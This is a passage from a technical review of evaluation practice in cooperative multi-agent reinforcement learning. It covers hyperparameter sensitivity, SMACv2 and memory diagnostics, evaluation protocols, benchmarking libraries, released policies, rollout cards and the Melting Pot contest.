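The gaps between algorithms in these studies are easier to judge when compared with the effect of hyperparameters alone. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) varied 15 hyperparameters in MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. The 18 tasks involve robot hands, groups of small drones, traffic lights and voltage control in power grids. They changed one setting at a time, starting from the same defaults for all three algorithms, and tested the resulting policies under normal conditions and with 13 kinds of disturbance, such as noisy observations.

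The reported total of 82,620 experiments equals 34 variants × 18 tasks × 27 test conditions × 5, so it apparently counts every test of a policy separately. The number of trained policies would then be closer to 3,060, which is still large for MARL.

In nine of the 18 tasks, hyperparameters affected the results more than the choice of algorithm did. Combining the settings that worked best raised performance under normal conditions by 52.6% on average, with no change to the algorithms. If a new method beats a badly configured baseline by 20% or 30%, the baseline's settings may therefore explain the whole lead.

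The nine-out-of-18 result depends partly on what Li and colleagues chose to vary. They let the learning rate range over a factor of 100, which probably included some values that no careful researcher would keep. A narrower range would make hyperparameters look less important, and a more varied set of algorithms would make the choice of algorithm look more important.

Some popular settings also had mixed effects. PopArt, which may have helped A3C overtake V-MPO in Melting Pot, could make policies worse under disturbances. A setting that improves a benchmark score may therefore not help under other conditions.

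*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers policy learning more generally, supports the same conclusion. Scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations it examined. On tasks with continuous actions, 25 to 50 tuning trials were enough to get most of the improvement in an algorithm's score, but the ranking of algorithms took more trials to stabilize. A researcher could therefore find good settings for every algorithm and still rank the algorithms wrongly.

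### Whether the re-runs are fair to new methods

Developers of a new algorithm could object that it needs its own tuning, and this has some force against the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who did little tuning. They ran most of the newer algorithms with settings that the original papers recommend for hard tasks, usually SMAC or Football. The standard algorithms used the defaults from EPyMARL, whose developers had also built the food-gathering and warehouse environments. The older methods may therefore have had an advantage on those tasks. That advantage can't explain the results in Overcooked, Pistonball or the pressure-plate tasks, which were not part of EPyMARL and where EMC and EOI mostly trailed the methods they build on. Papadopoulos and colleagues also report that preliminary tests showed no significant differences in performance, but they don't give the numbers.

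The objection is weaker against Hu and colleagues, who gave all the algorithms the same kind of search. It has little force against Formanek's team, because the copied scores came from the papers' own experiments, where each new method's developers had good reason to tune it well.

Equal treatment is also hard to define. A new method with an extra parameter to set might reasonably get more tuning trials than its rivals, but more trials also mean more chances of a lucky result. If two methods were equally good and every trial were an independent random draw, the one with twice as many trials would have the best tuning score two times out of three.

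Equal tuning budgets don't fully solve the problem. *TANDEM* (2026) tuned all its methods with the same budget, but its value-based baselines, the family that includes QMIX, followed an exploration schedule designed for 2,000 episodes when training lasted only 1,000. They were still choosing more than half of their actions at random when training ended. The final tests switched this randomness off, but the baselines had spent less time following their learned policies during training than the schedule intended. The paper discloses this in its appendix.

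Thorough tuning also takes a lot of compute. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) tuned five algorithms on three sets of tasks, with 75 trials each and four seeds per trial, for a total of 4,500 training runs before the final experiments began. Many teams don't have the resources for this. *Coordination Matters* (2026) ran a small search for its value-based methods but used EPyMARL's configurations for MAPPO and two others without adapting them to each environment. Such compromises are understandable, but they could produce the kind of gap that Hu and colleagues found in QMIX. No 2026 study seems to have re-run established MARL algorithms as broadly as the earlier studies did.

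Another possible reply is that a method should be judged on the tasks it was built for. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran no SMAC battles, so their results don't contradict MASER's or EMC's published scores there. They do count against the broader claim that both methods help agents explore when rewards are rare, as they are in the food-gathering and Overcooked tasks. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that both methods use early value estimates to guide exploration, and that these estimates are misleading when agents have hardly ever received a reward. This would explain why the methods work in only some tasks, but the study doesn't test it directly.

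None of these re-runs varied the fixed opponents. Hu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues used SMAC's scripted enemies, and Papadopoulos and colleagues chose tasks without any. Their results can therefore show whether an algorithm keeps its lead after better tuning or on a different task, but not whether it would keep that lead against a different opponent in the same task.

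## Diagnostic tests of what a benchmark score measures

An algorithm can keep its lead in every re-run and still lack the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. Most cooperative benchmarks are presented as tests of teamwork under uncertainty. Samvelyan and colleagues, who introduced SMAC, wrote that its battles "require learning rich cooperative behaviours under partial observability". Researchers have since tested such claims by hiding information from the agents, or giving them no memory, and checking whether scores fall.

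### Partial views and a shared reward

This setting is formally a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The game has a state s that no agent sees in full. Each agent chooses its actions using only what it has observed and done so far. The simulator then moves to a new state with probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), and the whole team receives one reward, R(s, a₁, …, aₙ).

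If a marine sees an enemy walk out of view, it has to remember where the enemy went, and a teammate that never saw the enemy may have to infer this from the marine's movements. In general, finding the best team policy under partial observability is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. But a partially observable benchmark can still be easy, because the hidden information may not matter. Most MARL algorithms handle hidden information by giving agents a recurrent network as memory. If a task depends on the past, agents with this memory should outperform agents without it.

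### Winning StarCraft battles by the clock

In 2022, when win rates on most SMAC maps were already close to 100%, *SMACv2* reported a more basic problem with the benchmark. If a game always starts the same way and has no randomness, some best policy needs only the time and the agent's identity, because the team can replay a fixed list of actions.

SMAC comes close to this. Its maps have fixed starting positions and unit types, and Michalski and colleagues later found that the enemy's single order never changes during a battle. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* had listed randomness among SMAC's features, on the grounds that the enemy behaves differently from run to run. Some randomness does exist: Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) mention in *JaxMARL*, a library of fast re-implementations, that StarCraft II processes actions in a random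 order. It was unclear whether there is enough randomness to matter.

To find out, the *SMACv2* team trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that observed only the current time step and their own identity number, and compared them with agents that received the usual observations as well. QMIX ran only on the maps that clock-following MAPPO agents hadn't completely solved. The paper plots the win rates as curves, averaged over three training seeds, and describes them in words:

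| Clock-following agents | Maps |
|---|---|
| MAPPO did as well as with normal observations | 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane |
| High win rates, but far below normal agents | 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m |
| QMIX did well | MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither algorithm learned a good policy | 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z |

However, the agents weren't completely blind. An appendix explains that they still received SMAC's list of available actions, which includes an attack on an enemy only when that enemy is in range. The experiment therefore shows that agents need very little, rather than none, of what they observe on these maps.

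Clock-following agents do well on MMM2, 2c_vs_64zg and 1c3s5z, three maps on which QMIX beat VDN in SMAC's original data. QMIX's lead on those maps is therefore weak evidence that it copes better with partial views, even if the lead is reproducible.

A second experiment examined QMIX's value estimates, which predict how much reward is still to come. The team hid every feature of the game from a new network and trained it to reproduce the estimates of a fully informed one. For most of an episode, the typical error was only 5% to 10% of the average estimate. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because the reward still to come tends to shrink as a battle goes on. Elapsed time alone should therefore predict it fairly well, even if the choice between two actions depends on what the agent sees.

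### What SMACv2 changed

Before every episode, SMACv2 draws units at random from three types for each of StarCraft's three races. It also randomizes starting positions, with the two armies either mirroring each other across the map or the enemy surrounding the team from four directions. Sight and attack ranges are based on those in the real game instead of being fixed at the same range for all units. Each race has five team sizes, from 5 against 5 to 20 against 23.

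Clock-following agents failed to learn a good policy on any of these scenarios. Normal agents won about half their battles against equal armies and very few when outnumbered 23 to 20. Hiding all the features added error to the value estimates equal to at least 12% of the average estimate on every SMACv2 scenario tested, compared with at most 7% on the old maps.

Randomness makes agents use their observations, but it doesn't necessarily make them depend on each other. *SMACv2* argues that this dependence requires one agent to see something that matters to a teammate and that the teammate can't see or infer. An optional harder mode creates such situations by letting only the first agent to spot an enemy see it for the rest of the episode. It also removes the list of available actions, which would otherwise reveal which enemies are in range. QMIX and MAPPO did poorly in this mode, although they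 came close to solving some of its scenarios when every agent could see every enemy in range.

The old maps can't be used in SMACv2, so its scores don't add to the earlier results on those maps. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) instead uses MessySMAC, which keeps the original maps and makes the observations random.

### Memory against no memory in 37 scenarios

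*SMACv2* tested one family of battles. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 scenarios from seven suites:

- three cooperative MPE games
- nine of the original SMAC maps and three SMACv2-style ones, all in SMAX, the approximate copy of SMAC that comes with JaxMARL
- five simulated robots from MaBrax, a version of MAMuJoCo
- two-player Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own
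- five Overcooked kitchens
- 11 kitchens from *OvercookedV2* (2025), which limits how far the cooks can see, gives them different information and randomises where they start

MAPPO and its independent counterpart, IPPO, were each trained with a recurrent network and with a memoryless one. Both algorithms were used in every environment except the original Overcooked, where both cooks see everything and MAPPO's better-informed critic would make no difference. Hyperparameters were tuned for each scenario, and every version was run with ten seeds.

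The memory test pairs runs that share a seed, an algorithm and a scenario, and subtracts one return from the other:

Δ = J(recurrent) − J(memoryless)

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then checks whether the differences tend to be positive. It ranks the ten differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. If recurrent agents lose four of the ten pairs but those are the four closest, the negative ranks add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. Chance alone would produce a sum that low 4.2% of the time, just under the 5% limit. If one of the losses ranked fifth instead of fourth, the result would no longer be under that limit. The test uses only the order of the differences, so one extreme run can't decide the result.

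### Measuring what agents respond to

Returns alone don't reveal how agents coordinate, so Tessera and colleagues added five measures based on mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If an agent goes left half the time and right half the time, its next move has one bit of uncertainty. An observation that always reveals the move carries one bit of information about it, and an irrelevant observation carries none. The conditional mutual information I(X; Y | Z) is the information X adds about Y for someone who already knows Z.

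In the formulas below, o is an agent's current observation, a its action, h its memory, and τ its record of observations and actions up to the previous step. For memoryless agents, a window of recent steps replaces h and τ.

- **Observation–action relevance**, I(o₁; a₁), measures how well an agent's current observation predicts its action.
- **History–action relevance**, I(h₁; a₁ | o₁), measures how much the agent's past adds to that prediction.
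- **Private information flow**, I(τ₁, o₁; a₂ | τ₂, o₂), measures how much agent 1's information helps to predict agent 2's action, beyond everything agent 2 knows itself.
- **Action–action coupling**, I(a₁; a₂ | o₁, o₂), measures whether two agents' simultaneous actions go together more than their observations explain, as when two agents always split up in the same way.
- **Directed action information**, (1/T) Σₜ I(τ₁; a₂ | τ₂), measures how well agent 1's past predicts agent 2's next action, beyond agent 2's own past, averaged over the T steps of an episode.

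Dividing each measure by the uncertainty it could have removed puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A measure counts as present only if it exceeds the average obtained after shuffling each agent's actions within the episode.

Four criteria use these measures. A scenario meets the memory criterion if recurrent agents do significantly better than memoryless ones and their history–action relevance passes the shuffling check. Each of the other three criteria requires one measure to pass the same check: private information flow, action–action coupling or directed action information. Observation–action relevance isn't a criterion, but it may help predict how much observation noise lowers scores. It was higher in MPE's Spread than in Simple Reference, and adding noise to the observations of memoryless IPPO agents lowered scores more in Spread.

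### Where memory helped

| Suite | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
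| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory gave a significant advantage in 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%). All 37 passed the check for history–action relevance, so this count depends entirely on the returns. Agents' actions are apparently related to their past almost everywhere, but this often doesn't improve their scores.

The results for each suite are more informative than the overall 43%, which averages over very different suites. Memory helped in none of the 16 Overcooked scenarios, five of which are fully observable. In the other suites, it helped in 16 of 21 scenarios (76%).

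A test with ten seeds can miss a modest advantage, but that probably explains few of the 21 negative results. In 14 of them the median difference was below zero, so memoryless agents tended to do better. The result for Hanabi is more surprising, since players have to deduce their own cards from clues. The observation format may be part of the reason. The earlier paper *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) mentions that its Hanabi agents could see the entire discard pile, so they had less to remember.

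Only three to eight of the 37 scenarios met all four criteria. All three MPE scenarios did, and based on the table, at most four of the original SMAC maps and one MaBrax scenario could have as well.

### How MPE can pass and still be exhausted

MPE was the only suite in which every scenario met all four criteria, which is some evidence against the view that it is outdated. Rutherford and colleagues left MPE out of the minimal sets of environments they recommend for four kinds of MARL research. Papadopoulos and colleagues made Spread harder by using more agents and fewer training steps than earlier work, and *FlickerFusion* (2024) introduced MPEv2, an enhanced version in which agents can join or leave during a game.

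A benchmark is exhausted when good algorithms all score about the same on it, whereas the diagnostics test whether agents can get that score without memory or coordination. An exhausted benchmark may therefore still require these abilities.

The three MPE games also contain very little besides the coordination problem. In Speaker–Listener, the agent that moves learns the goal only from a three-number message sent by an agent that can't move. Memory raised the return by 14.84, and this game had the highest directed action information of the three, as expected when one agent depends on another's messages. Private information flow was highest in Spread, where agents can't send each other messages. In Simple Reference, each agent knows the other's goal and can describe it at every step through a wider channel. History–action relevance was only about 0.06 there, yet memory still raised the return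 by 6.50, so a game can evidently meet the memory criterion without hiding much information from the agents.

MPE is therefore a reasonable place to check that a new method for memory or communication works at all, but a poor one to show that it beats strong rivals, and a ranking found there may not hold elsewhere. The set that Rutherford and colleagues recommend for cooperative algorithms (SMAX, Hanabi and Overcooked) has nearly the opposite problem, because memory made no significant difference in two of the three.

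The MPE result also rests on only three games, which don't include predator-prey, the MPE game in which researchers most often freeze a co-player. The appendix lists tuned settings for predator-prey (as "Tag"), but the results don't include it.

### How far to trust the measures

Tessera and colleagues state that their probes describe the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned, and that other algorithms could give different results on the same task. If a memoryless policy reaches a high return, that return doesn't require memory, whatever other algorithms might do. Even if recurrent agents do better, there may be an equally good memoryless policy that neither algorithm found. If both kinds of agent get stuck at a low return, as could happen in a hard kitchen, the comparison can't be used to determine what a high return would require.

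The information measures are less reliable than the returns. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so its history–action relevance should be exactly zero. On the map 3s5z, the published estimate is 0.07 for memoryless IPPO agents and 0.05 for recurrent MAPPO agents. The two estimates use different proxies for the history, so they aren't strictly comparable, but estimation error alone can evidently produce values of this size.

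The same problem affects private information flow for every agent in the study. Each agent acts on its own memory and observation, plus its own random draw. Once agent 2's memory and observation are known, agent 1 provides no further information about agent 2's action, so the true value is again zero. The estimates are presumably positive because the method doesn't fully account for what agent 2 already knows. Shuffling the actions doesn't correct this error, since it also breaks the link between agent 2's action and observation.

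The measure may still be useful as a rough indicator. The property it measures appeared in one of five Overcooked kitchens and nine of 11 in OvercookedV2, which was designed to give cooks different information. But it also appeared in two-thirds of the original maps and two-thirds of the SMACv2-style maps, and it would be risky to conclude from this that SMACv2's redesign failed to make agents more dependent on each other.

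The threshold for counting a measure as present is also low, because an estimate would exceed the average of the shuffled data about half the time even with no real dependence and no bias. A scenario passes if any of its four combinations of algorithm and network passes, and with four independent tries the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or 94%. Different combinations can also satisfy different criteria, so a scenario can meet all four even if no single team does. Tessera and colleagues advise caution with borderline cases and point out that the measures show statistical dependence, not causation. The comparison of returns avoids all these problems and is the best evidence in the study.

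### Fixed co-players change the result

The 2025 paper has direct evidence that the choice of co-players affects what such tests find. In its Prediction Game, four agents each pick an action and guess what the others will pick, and the team is rewarded for correct guesses. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions. When all four learned together, recurrent agents scored 9.97, close to the maximum, while memoryless agents that saw nothing scored 9.23 because they had settled on predictable habits.

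The team then replaced two of the trained agents with fixed partners that step through the actions in a regular cycle. Scores fell to 4.80 for the recurrent agents and 4.62 for the blind, memoryless ones. Finally, the team trained agents from scratch alongside fixed partners whose cycles started at a random point in each episode. The recurrent agents learned to predict these partners, the memoryless agents did worse and the blind agents failed. Although the rules stayed the same throughout, agents needed both observation and memory with these partners and neither with the original co-players.

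The random starting point probably matters as much as the fixed policy. If the partners began every episode at the same point in their cycle, a recurrent agent could memorize the cycle and count steps without observing them. SMAC's scripted enemy is closer to that case, which helps explain why acting on the timestep works there. A recurrent network can also count timesteps, so some of the advantage of memory on SMAX's original maps, where starting positions are fixed, could come from that rather than from inferring hidden information.

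The SMAX results don't automatically apply to SMAC, because the enemies behave differently. SMAC's enemies follow a single scripted order, and SMACv2's chase the nearest agent using information about the whole map. According to Rutherford and colleagues, SMAX's enemies search for targets using only what they can see. The 3s5z map therefore has the same armies in SMAC and SMAX but different enemy behaviour, and might require a different amount of memory in each.

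Trained opponents could have an even larger effect. Focal agents may need memory against an opponent that has memory, but if an opponent always makes the same moves, they can simply learn those moves. Trained opponents are now appearing in StarCraft research through SMAC-HARD, an extension of SMAC that lets researchers control the enemy. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses its scenarios with a mixture of opponent strategies. In November 2026, *SLICR* went further and trained enemy teams with VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, then froze them as opponents. Whether agents need memory in those battles may depend on which checkpoints they face. Neither paper by Tessera and colleagues reports a test with trained, frozen co-players. Running the memory comparison in predator-prey against two different frozen prey would be an easy way to start.

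## Proposed remedies and the evidence that they work

Proposals for making MARL results more reliable range from a standard number of training runs to test partners that only the organisers can inspect. Researchers have adopted several of them at least in part, but hardly anyone has measured whether they make results easier to reproduce. The case for them therefore rests mostly on the problems they ought to prevent.

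### The 2022 evaluation protocol

Gorsane and colleagues followed their survey of 75 papers with a protocol for cooperative MARL. It consists largely of default settings, which researchers may change if an environment calls for it:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Training length | 2 million steps (off-policy) or 20 million (on-policy) |
| Training runs | 10 per algorithm and task |
| Tests during training | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps |
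| Final test | 320 episodes with the best policy found during training |
| Summary across tasks | Interquartile mean with a 95% stratified bootstrap interval |

Off-policy algorithms such as QMIX get fewer training steps because they can learn from stored experience many times, while on-policy algorithms such as MAPPO need fresh experience for each update. The test settings and the 2 million steps were already common in the literature. The figure of ten runs comes from Agarwal and colleagues.

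The final test is meant to remove the effect of luck. A run of 2 million steps stops for testing 200 times, and the policy with the best average over 32 episodes probably did well partly because some of those episodes were easy. Testing it on 320 new episodes gives a fairer score. That score comes from the best policy even if performance peaked halfway through training and then collapsed, so readers also need the learning curves.

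Before combining tasks, the protocol rescales returns so that the lowest on each task becomes 0 and the highest 1. If three algorithms have returns of 10, 15 and 20, the one with 15 scores 0.5. Adding a fourth algorithm with a return of 30 would lower that score to 0.25, although the policy hasn't changed. Readers therefore can't compare rescaled scores from different papers, and they need the raw data that the protocol asks researchers to publish.

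Other rules address problems the survey found. Environment designers should name a minimum set of scenarios, so that nobody can choose maps after seeing the results. Every baseline should get the same computing budget for tuning. Papers should report all hyperparameters, code-level details and software. The protocol provides templates for this reporting, inspired by "model cards" (short documents that describe a trained network and its performance).

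The main drawback is the added computation. Comparing five algorithms on SMAC's original 14 maps, with ten runs per algorithm on each map, would take 700 training runs, twice as many as with the usual five. Singh and colleagues warn that even SMACv2 can require too much computation for this many runs because it runs a full video game. They are more hopeful about simulators written in JAX, a library that lets the whole training loop run on a graphics card.

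No survey has counted how many papers have followed the protocol since 2023, but recent examples suggest that researchers use only parts of it. *GARDEN* (2026), a method for designing rewards automatically, used ten training seeds but reports a plain mean and standard error. It also developed each reward only once, so, as the paper acknowledges, the ten seeds don't show how much the result depends on luck in the reward search. *SACHI* (2026) reports interquartile means with bootstrap intervals, but scores each run by its average return over the last 5% of training instead of retesting the best policy. Both choices are defensible. Neither paper is clear evidence of the protocol's influence, since the same tools were also available from Agarwal and colleagues, and the later guidelines for offline MARL also ask for ten seeds and 32 test episodes.

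It is also unknown whether results agree more closely across papers that follow the protocol than across papers that don't. The protocol covers only cooperative tasks, so it has no default for the number of fixed co-players, which can matter more than the number of training runs.

### What a shared library can fix

*BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) implements much of this advice in software. The library defines an experiment as an algorithm, a task, a neural network design, a seed and a set of hyperparameters. It keeps the settings in plain text files, separate from the code, and checks their types and values before training starts, so some mistakes stop the run instead of silently changing it. It can also write results in the format that the protocol's plotting tools need. A researcher can share an experiment by sending a few files and the library's version number.

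BenchMARL removes many of the differences in code and settings that make one paper's QMIX stronger than another's, but it doesn't ensure that researchers run enough experiments. Its first benchmark compares nine algorithms on three robot tasks, using the recommended interquartile means and bootstrap intervals but only three seeds. Agarwal and colleagues found that such intervals are too narrow with that few seeds.

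The library also leaves frozen co-players to the user. It trains groups of agents independently, and a user can add code that pauses one group, so it should be possible to freeze a trained prey and keep training the predators. But a frozen co-player isn't a standard component of an experiment, so two researchers could share identical settings for algorithm, task and network and still load different prey. BenchMARL lists 49 tasks for Melting Pot, close to the suite's number of substrates and far below its 250 scenarios, so these tasks apparently don't include the scenarios' bots.

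Claims that a platform makes experiments easier to share can be tested. *MARGoS* (2026), which presents a platform for MARL experiments in the robot simulator ARGoS, describes a comparison of ten manual hand-offs with ten through the platform. The comparison measures the steps and time each hand-off takes and whether it succeeds, using thresholds fixed before data collection. A similar test for frozen co-players would check whether the recipient ends up with the right policy.

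### Released policies for football and robots

Anyone can download the football policies described in GRF MARL's *Pre-trained Policies*. They cover five-against-five and eleven-against-eleven matches, and each comes as three files: the policy network, its critic and a description of the model. The critic helps people who want to continue training. To use a policy as an opponent, a user enters its location in a settings file.

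The page also has charts that rank the policies on seven football statistics, such as passing, possession and defence. They help users choose an opponent with a particular style, but they only compare the policies with each other, so the best defender in the set could still be a poor one. The page doesn't give the training rewards, training opponents, seeds or software versions, although some of this may be in the description files. It does warn that the models are tied to the project's own framework. In the example settings, the game's built-in bot also loads under the label "pretrained", so that label alone doesn't show whether the opponent was a network.

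*HARL-A* documents more about training. Its paper names the algorithm, HAPPO, and gives reward formulas for each stage of its robot sumo game, but omits the values of several constants in them. It also describes three ways to train robots: both teams at once, in turns, or against a fixed opponent. But the table of released policies doesn't show which method produced each policy. It covers 16 environments and lists only whether each has a starting checkpoint and whether it has a fully trained policy.

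The table also conflicts with the text. The paper offers a trained version of a football match between a four-legged robot and a wheeled one, and presents policies with a shared critic as a way to study that design without repeating the training. But the table lists only starting checkpoints for these environments. The files may have changed since, but a user can't tell from the paper which statement is right.

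HARL-A keeps observations the same length at every stage of training by filling unused positions with zeros, so a policy from an early stage loads without an error in a later one. But the weights for an input that has always been zero normally stay untrained. If someone uses the early policy as a frozen opponent in the later game, nonzero values will pass through weights that are still more or less random. The makers avoid this by continuing to train the policy at each stage.

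The paper evaluates each checkpoint in 1,000 parallel games against one fixed baseline. Win rates rose, partly because the robots learned to exploit that baseline's weaknesses. The paper lists this narrow test among its limitations and suggests adding matches against unfamiliar opponents.

### A usable record of a frozen policy

These two releases and the failures described earlier suggest what a record should contain:

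| Entry | Contents | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The checkpoint's hash (a fingerprint calculated from the file) and release number | Loading a similarly named bot, as in Melting Pot's Clean Up |
| Training | Algorithm, every reward value, partners and opponents, length, seed, and how the makers chose the final checkpoint | Guesswork when someone needs a comparable policy for a new map |
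| Observations and actions | Order, units, scaling statistics and action codes | A prey that steers left when it should steer right |
| Software | Exact versions, including the wrapper around the policy | Losses like KEEP's 100 points without its busy check |
| Action choice | Whether the policy samples its actions or takes the most probable one | A drop like KEEP's from −187 to −552 |
| Known weaknesses | Opponents it loses to, tricks that beat it, situations it never met in training | Mistaking an exploit for general skill |

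The checklist that Rice and colleagues wrote for CAGE 4 already covers the checkpoint's identity and how it picks actions. Most of the other entries take little work because the policy's makers know them when they export it, and a script could fill in the hash and the software versions. Finding the policy's weaknesses takes more work. For example, the makers could train a new agent solely to beat the policy and describe how it wins.

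No study has compared how well people reuse policies with and without such a record. The best evidence is indirect. KEEP's released checkpoint reproduced its published score, while retraining from the released code mostly did not. A record without the checkpoint would therefore be a poor substitute for the policy.

### Rollout cards

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes publishing the rollouts behind a score, because even a well-documented policy doesn't show what happened in them. A rollout is the record of one episode, including what the agent observed, what it did and how the environment responded. A rollout card also includes the rule used to compute the score from the rollouts and a "drops manifest", which lists what the rule left out. If a score uses only the total reward, for example, the manifest would list how long each action took.

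Masters and colleagues examined how 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating agents handle such choices. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most dropped these runs without showing a count, and some included them in the score without notice. They also collected 37 cases in which two programs could give different success rates, costs or timings for comparable work. In one case, the same language model scored 63.7 on a multiple-choice test with one evaluation program and 48.8 with another.

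They then re-scored published outputs without running any agent again:

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Software that runs the test | 0.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Whether a missing answer counts as a failure | Gap between two systems falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
| τ-bench (tool use) | Checking the final database or the agent's actions | Up to 16.9 points; GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places |
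| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Beating the median entry or winning gold | Pass rate falls from 34.2% to 13.3% |

The drop in the last row is less surprising than its size suggests, because winning gold is harder than beating the median. The τ-bench result is stronger evidence of a problem, since both graders aim to measure whether the agent completed its task. Researchers can also use old records to answer new questions. In a safety benchmark, 1,002 of 4,855 responses that looked safe as text came with a forbidden action.

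These re-scored and reanalysed episodes all come from language-model agents. The audit includes reinforcement learning libraries, but the ones the paper discusses train language models. Its figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often MARL rankings depend on a scoring rule. Similar effects occur in MARL. For example, the share of KEEP's Restores that count as correct depends on the definition, and EPyMARL can either add or average the predators' rewards.

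Masters and colleagues argue for rollout cards partly because repeating a language-model experiment is expensive and the underlying models keep changing. This argument is weaker in MARL, where a small policy can play thousands of new episodes with little compute, provided that its checkpoint and simulator still work. Saved episodes would remain available if either stopped working. For standard predator-prey, the observations, actions and rewards of all 320 final test episodes would take up only about 2 megabytes. Melting Pot's images need far more space, roughly 160 megabytes per 1,000 steps with seven players before compression.

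If the simulator is deterministic, researchers can store only the actions and recreate the rest of each game from them. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach to replay exactly all 7,200 games from the first tournament of their new combat game for teams of five. They then calculated measures of teamwork that the original results didn't include. This is direct evidence from MARL that preserved games can be reused, though an exact replay needs the same software and model of graphics card. The study also shows a danger of easy reanalysis, since the team tested 138 measures on just nine entrants and only one trend remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

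### Hidden partners in the Melting Pot contest

A benchmark's makers can also keep the test partners secret. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that did this for four substrates, including Clean Up. Teams trained agents however they liked and submitted them to a server, which placed them among bots. The score was the submitted agents' average return, rescaled so that 1 matched the best earlier baseline.

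| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 hidden | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 hidden, including those 12 | 80 | 23 | 8 |

The scenarios changed and most teams dropped out after the first phase, so the unchanged figure of eight doesn't show that the agents coped equally well with familiar and hidden bots. The final test also wasn't completely new, because the 12 practice scenarios made up almost a quarter of it. For ten days, teams could adjust their agents after seeing scores on those scenarios.

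The winning entry used handwritten rules for each substrate instead of learning. Its developers refined the rules by watching games. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the winning agents began Territory: Rooms, a game about claiming walls, with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. A neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence had to be a bot, and the agents could then attack it. In Clean Up, they lined up along a wall and took on different jobs after 35 steps. Another team used a similar line-up to recognise its own agents.

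Hidden bots couldn't prevent the use of a secret signal, because the signal works against any bot that doesn't know it. Trivedi and colleagues found that several high-scoring teams earned their points at the bots' expense, although the contest was meant to reward cooperation. The top two teams also did very well in a few substrates and badly in others. The organisers concluded that they should have made the final scenarios more different from the public ones, ranked teams on each substrate separately, and also measured how well the bots did. Switching to the interquartile mean would not have helped, because it left the ranking unchanged.

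One of the top six teams trained its agents with the released bots, saw no significant benefit and abandoned the idea. This suggests that access to the test partners doesn't guarantee a better score, although it is only one team, and it blamed technical difficulties for the slow training.

### Public or hidden co-players

Benchmark designers can hide the test partners so that researchers can't tune their methods to them. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) do this in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, which presents a benchmark for the card game Hanabi. They trained four artificial partners on more than 147,000 games between people and keep the partners on a server. Researchers must register an experiment before their agent plays 1,000 games with these partners. Only about 2% of the human games are public, partly to encourage methods that need little data.

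Hidden partners can still be documented. Dizdarević and colleagues publish their hyperparameters and explain that they first trained each partner to imitate people, then improved it through practice with copies of itself, penalising moves that strayed too far from the imitation. But outsiders can't rebuild the same partners without the private games, so anyone who wants a comparable score depends on the server. The documentation for the challenge (AH2AC2) directs users to a submission procedure and a public leaderboard, both of which someone has to maintain. If the server closed, nobody could add to the existing scores.

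Public partners remain available after their host shuts down, and researchers can inspect them, train against them and use them in new experiments. Hawili and colleagues plan to release the code and all checkpoints for every entrant in their monthly tournament. In an experiment with the first nine entrants, they replaced one member of the best learned team with an agent from another method. The team did worse in 24 of 25 cases, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. An outside group would need the checkpoints to extend this experiment.

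To limit overfitting, the tournament's organisers will run each team's training script themselves, on maps that exclude the test maps, and draw the random seed for the games only after training ends. A newcomer can still train against the exact opponents that will determine its rating. Hawili and colleagues expect later rounds to expose narrow strategies, because an established entrant has to keep beating newcomers it has never met. This is plausible but untested, as the first regular round isn't due until January 2027. The organisers will also train each entry only once, and the published intervals cover only new games between the same checkpoints, so a lucky training run could earn a place that the method wouldn't keep if retrained.

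Inspection also matters for the quality of the test. Google DeepMind later had to correct one scenario written for the contest and delete another. It is unclear whether these mistakes affected the contest, but entrants could not look for them while the scenarios were hidden.

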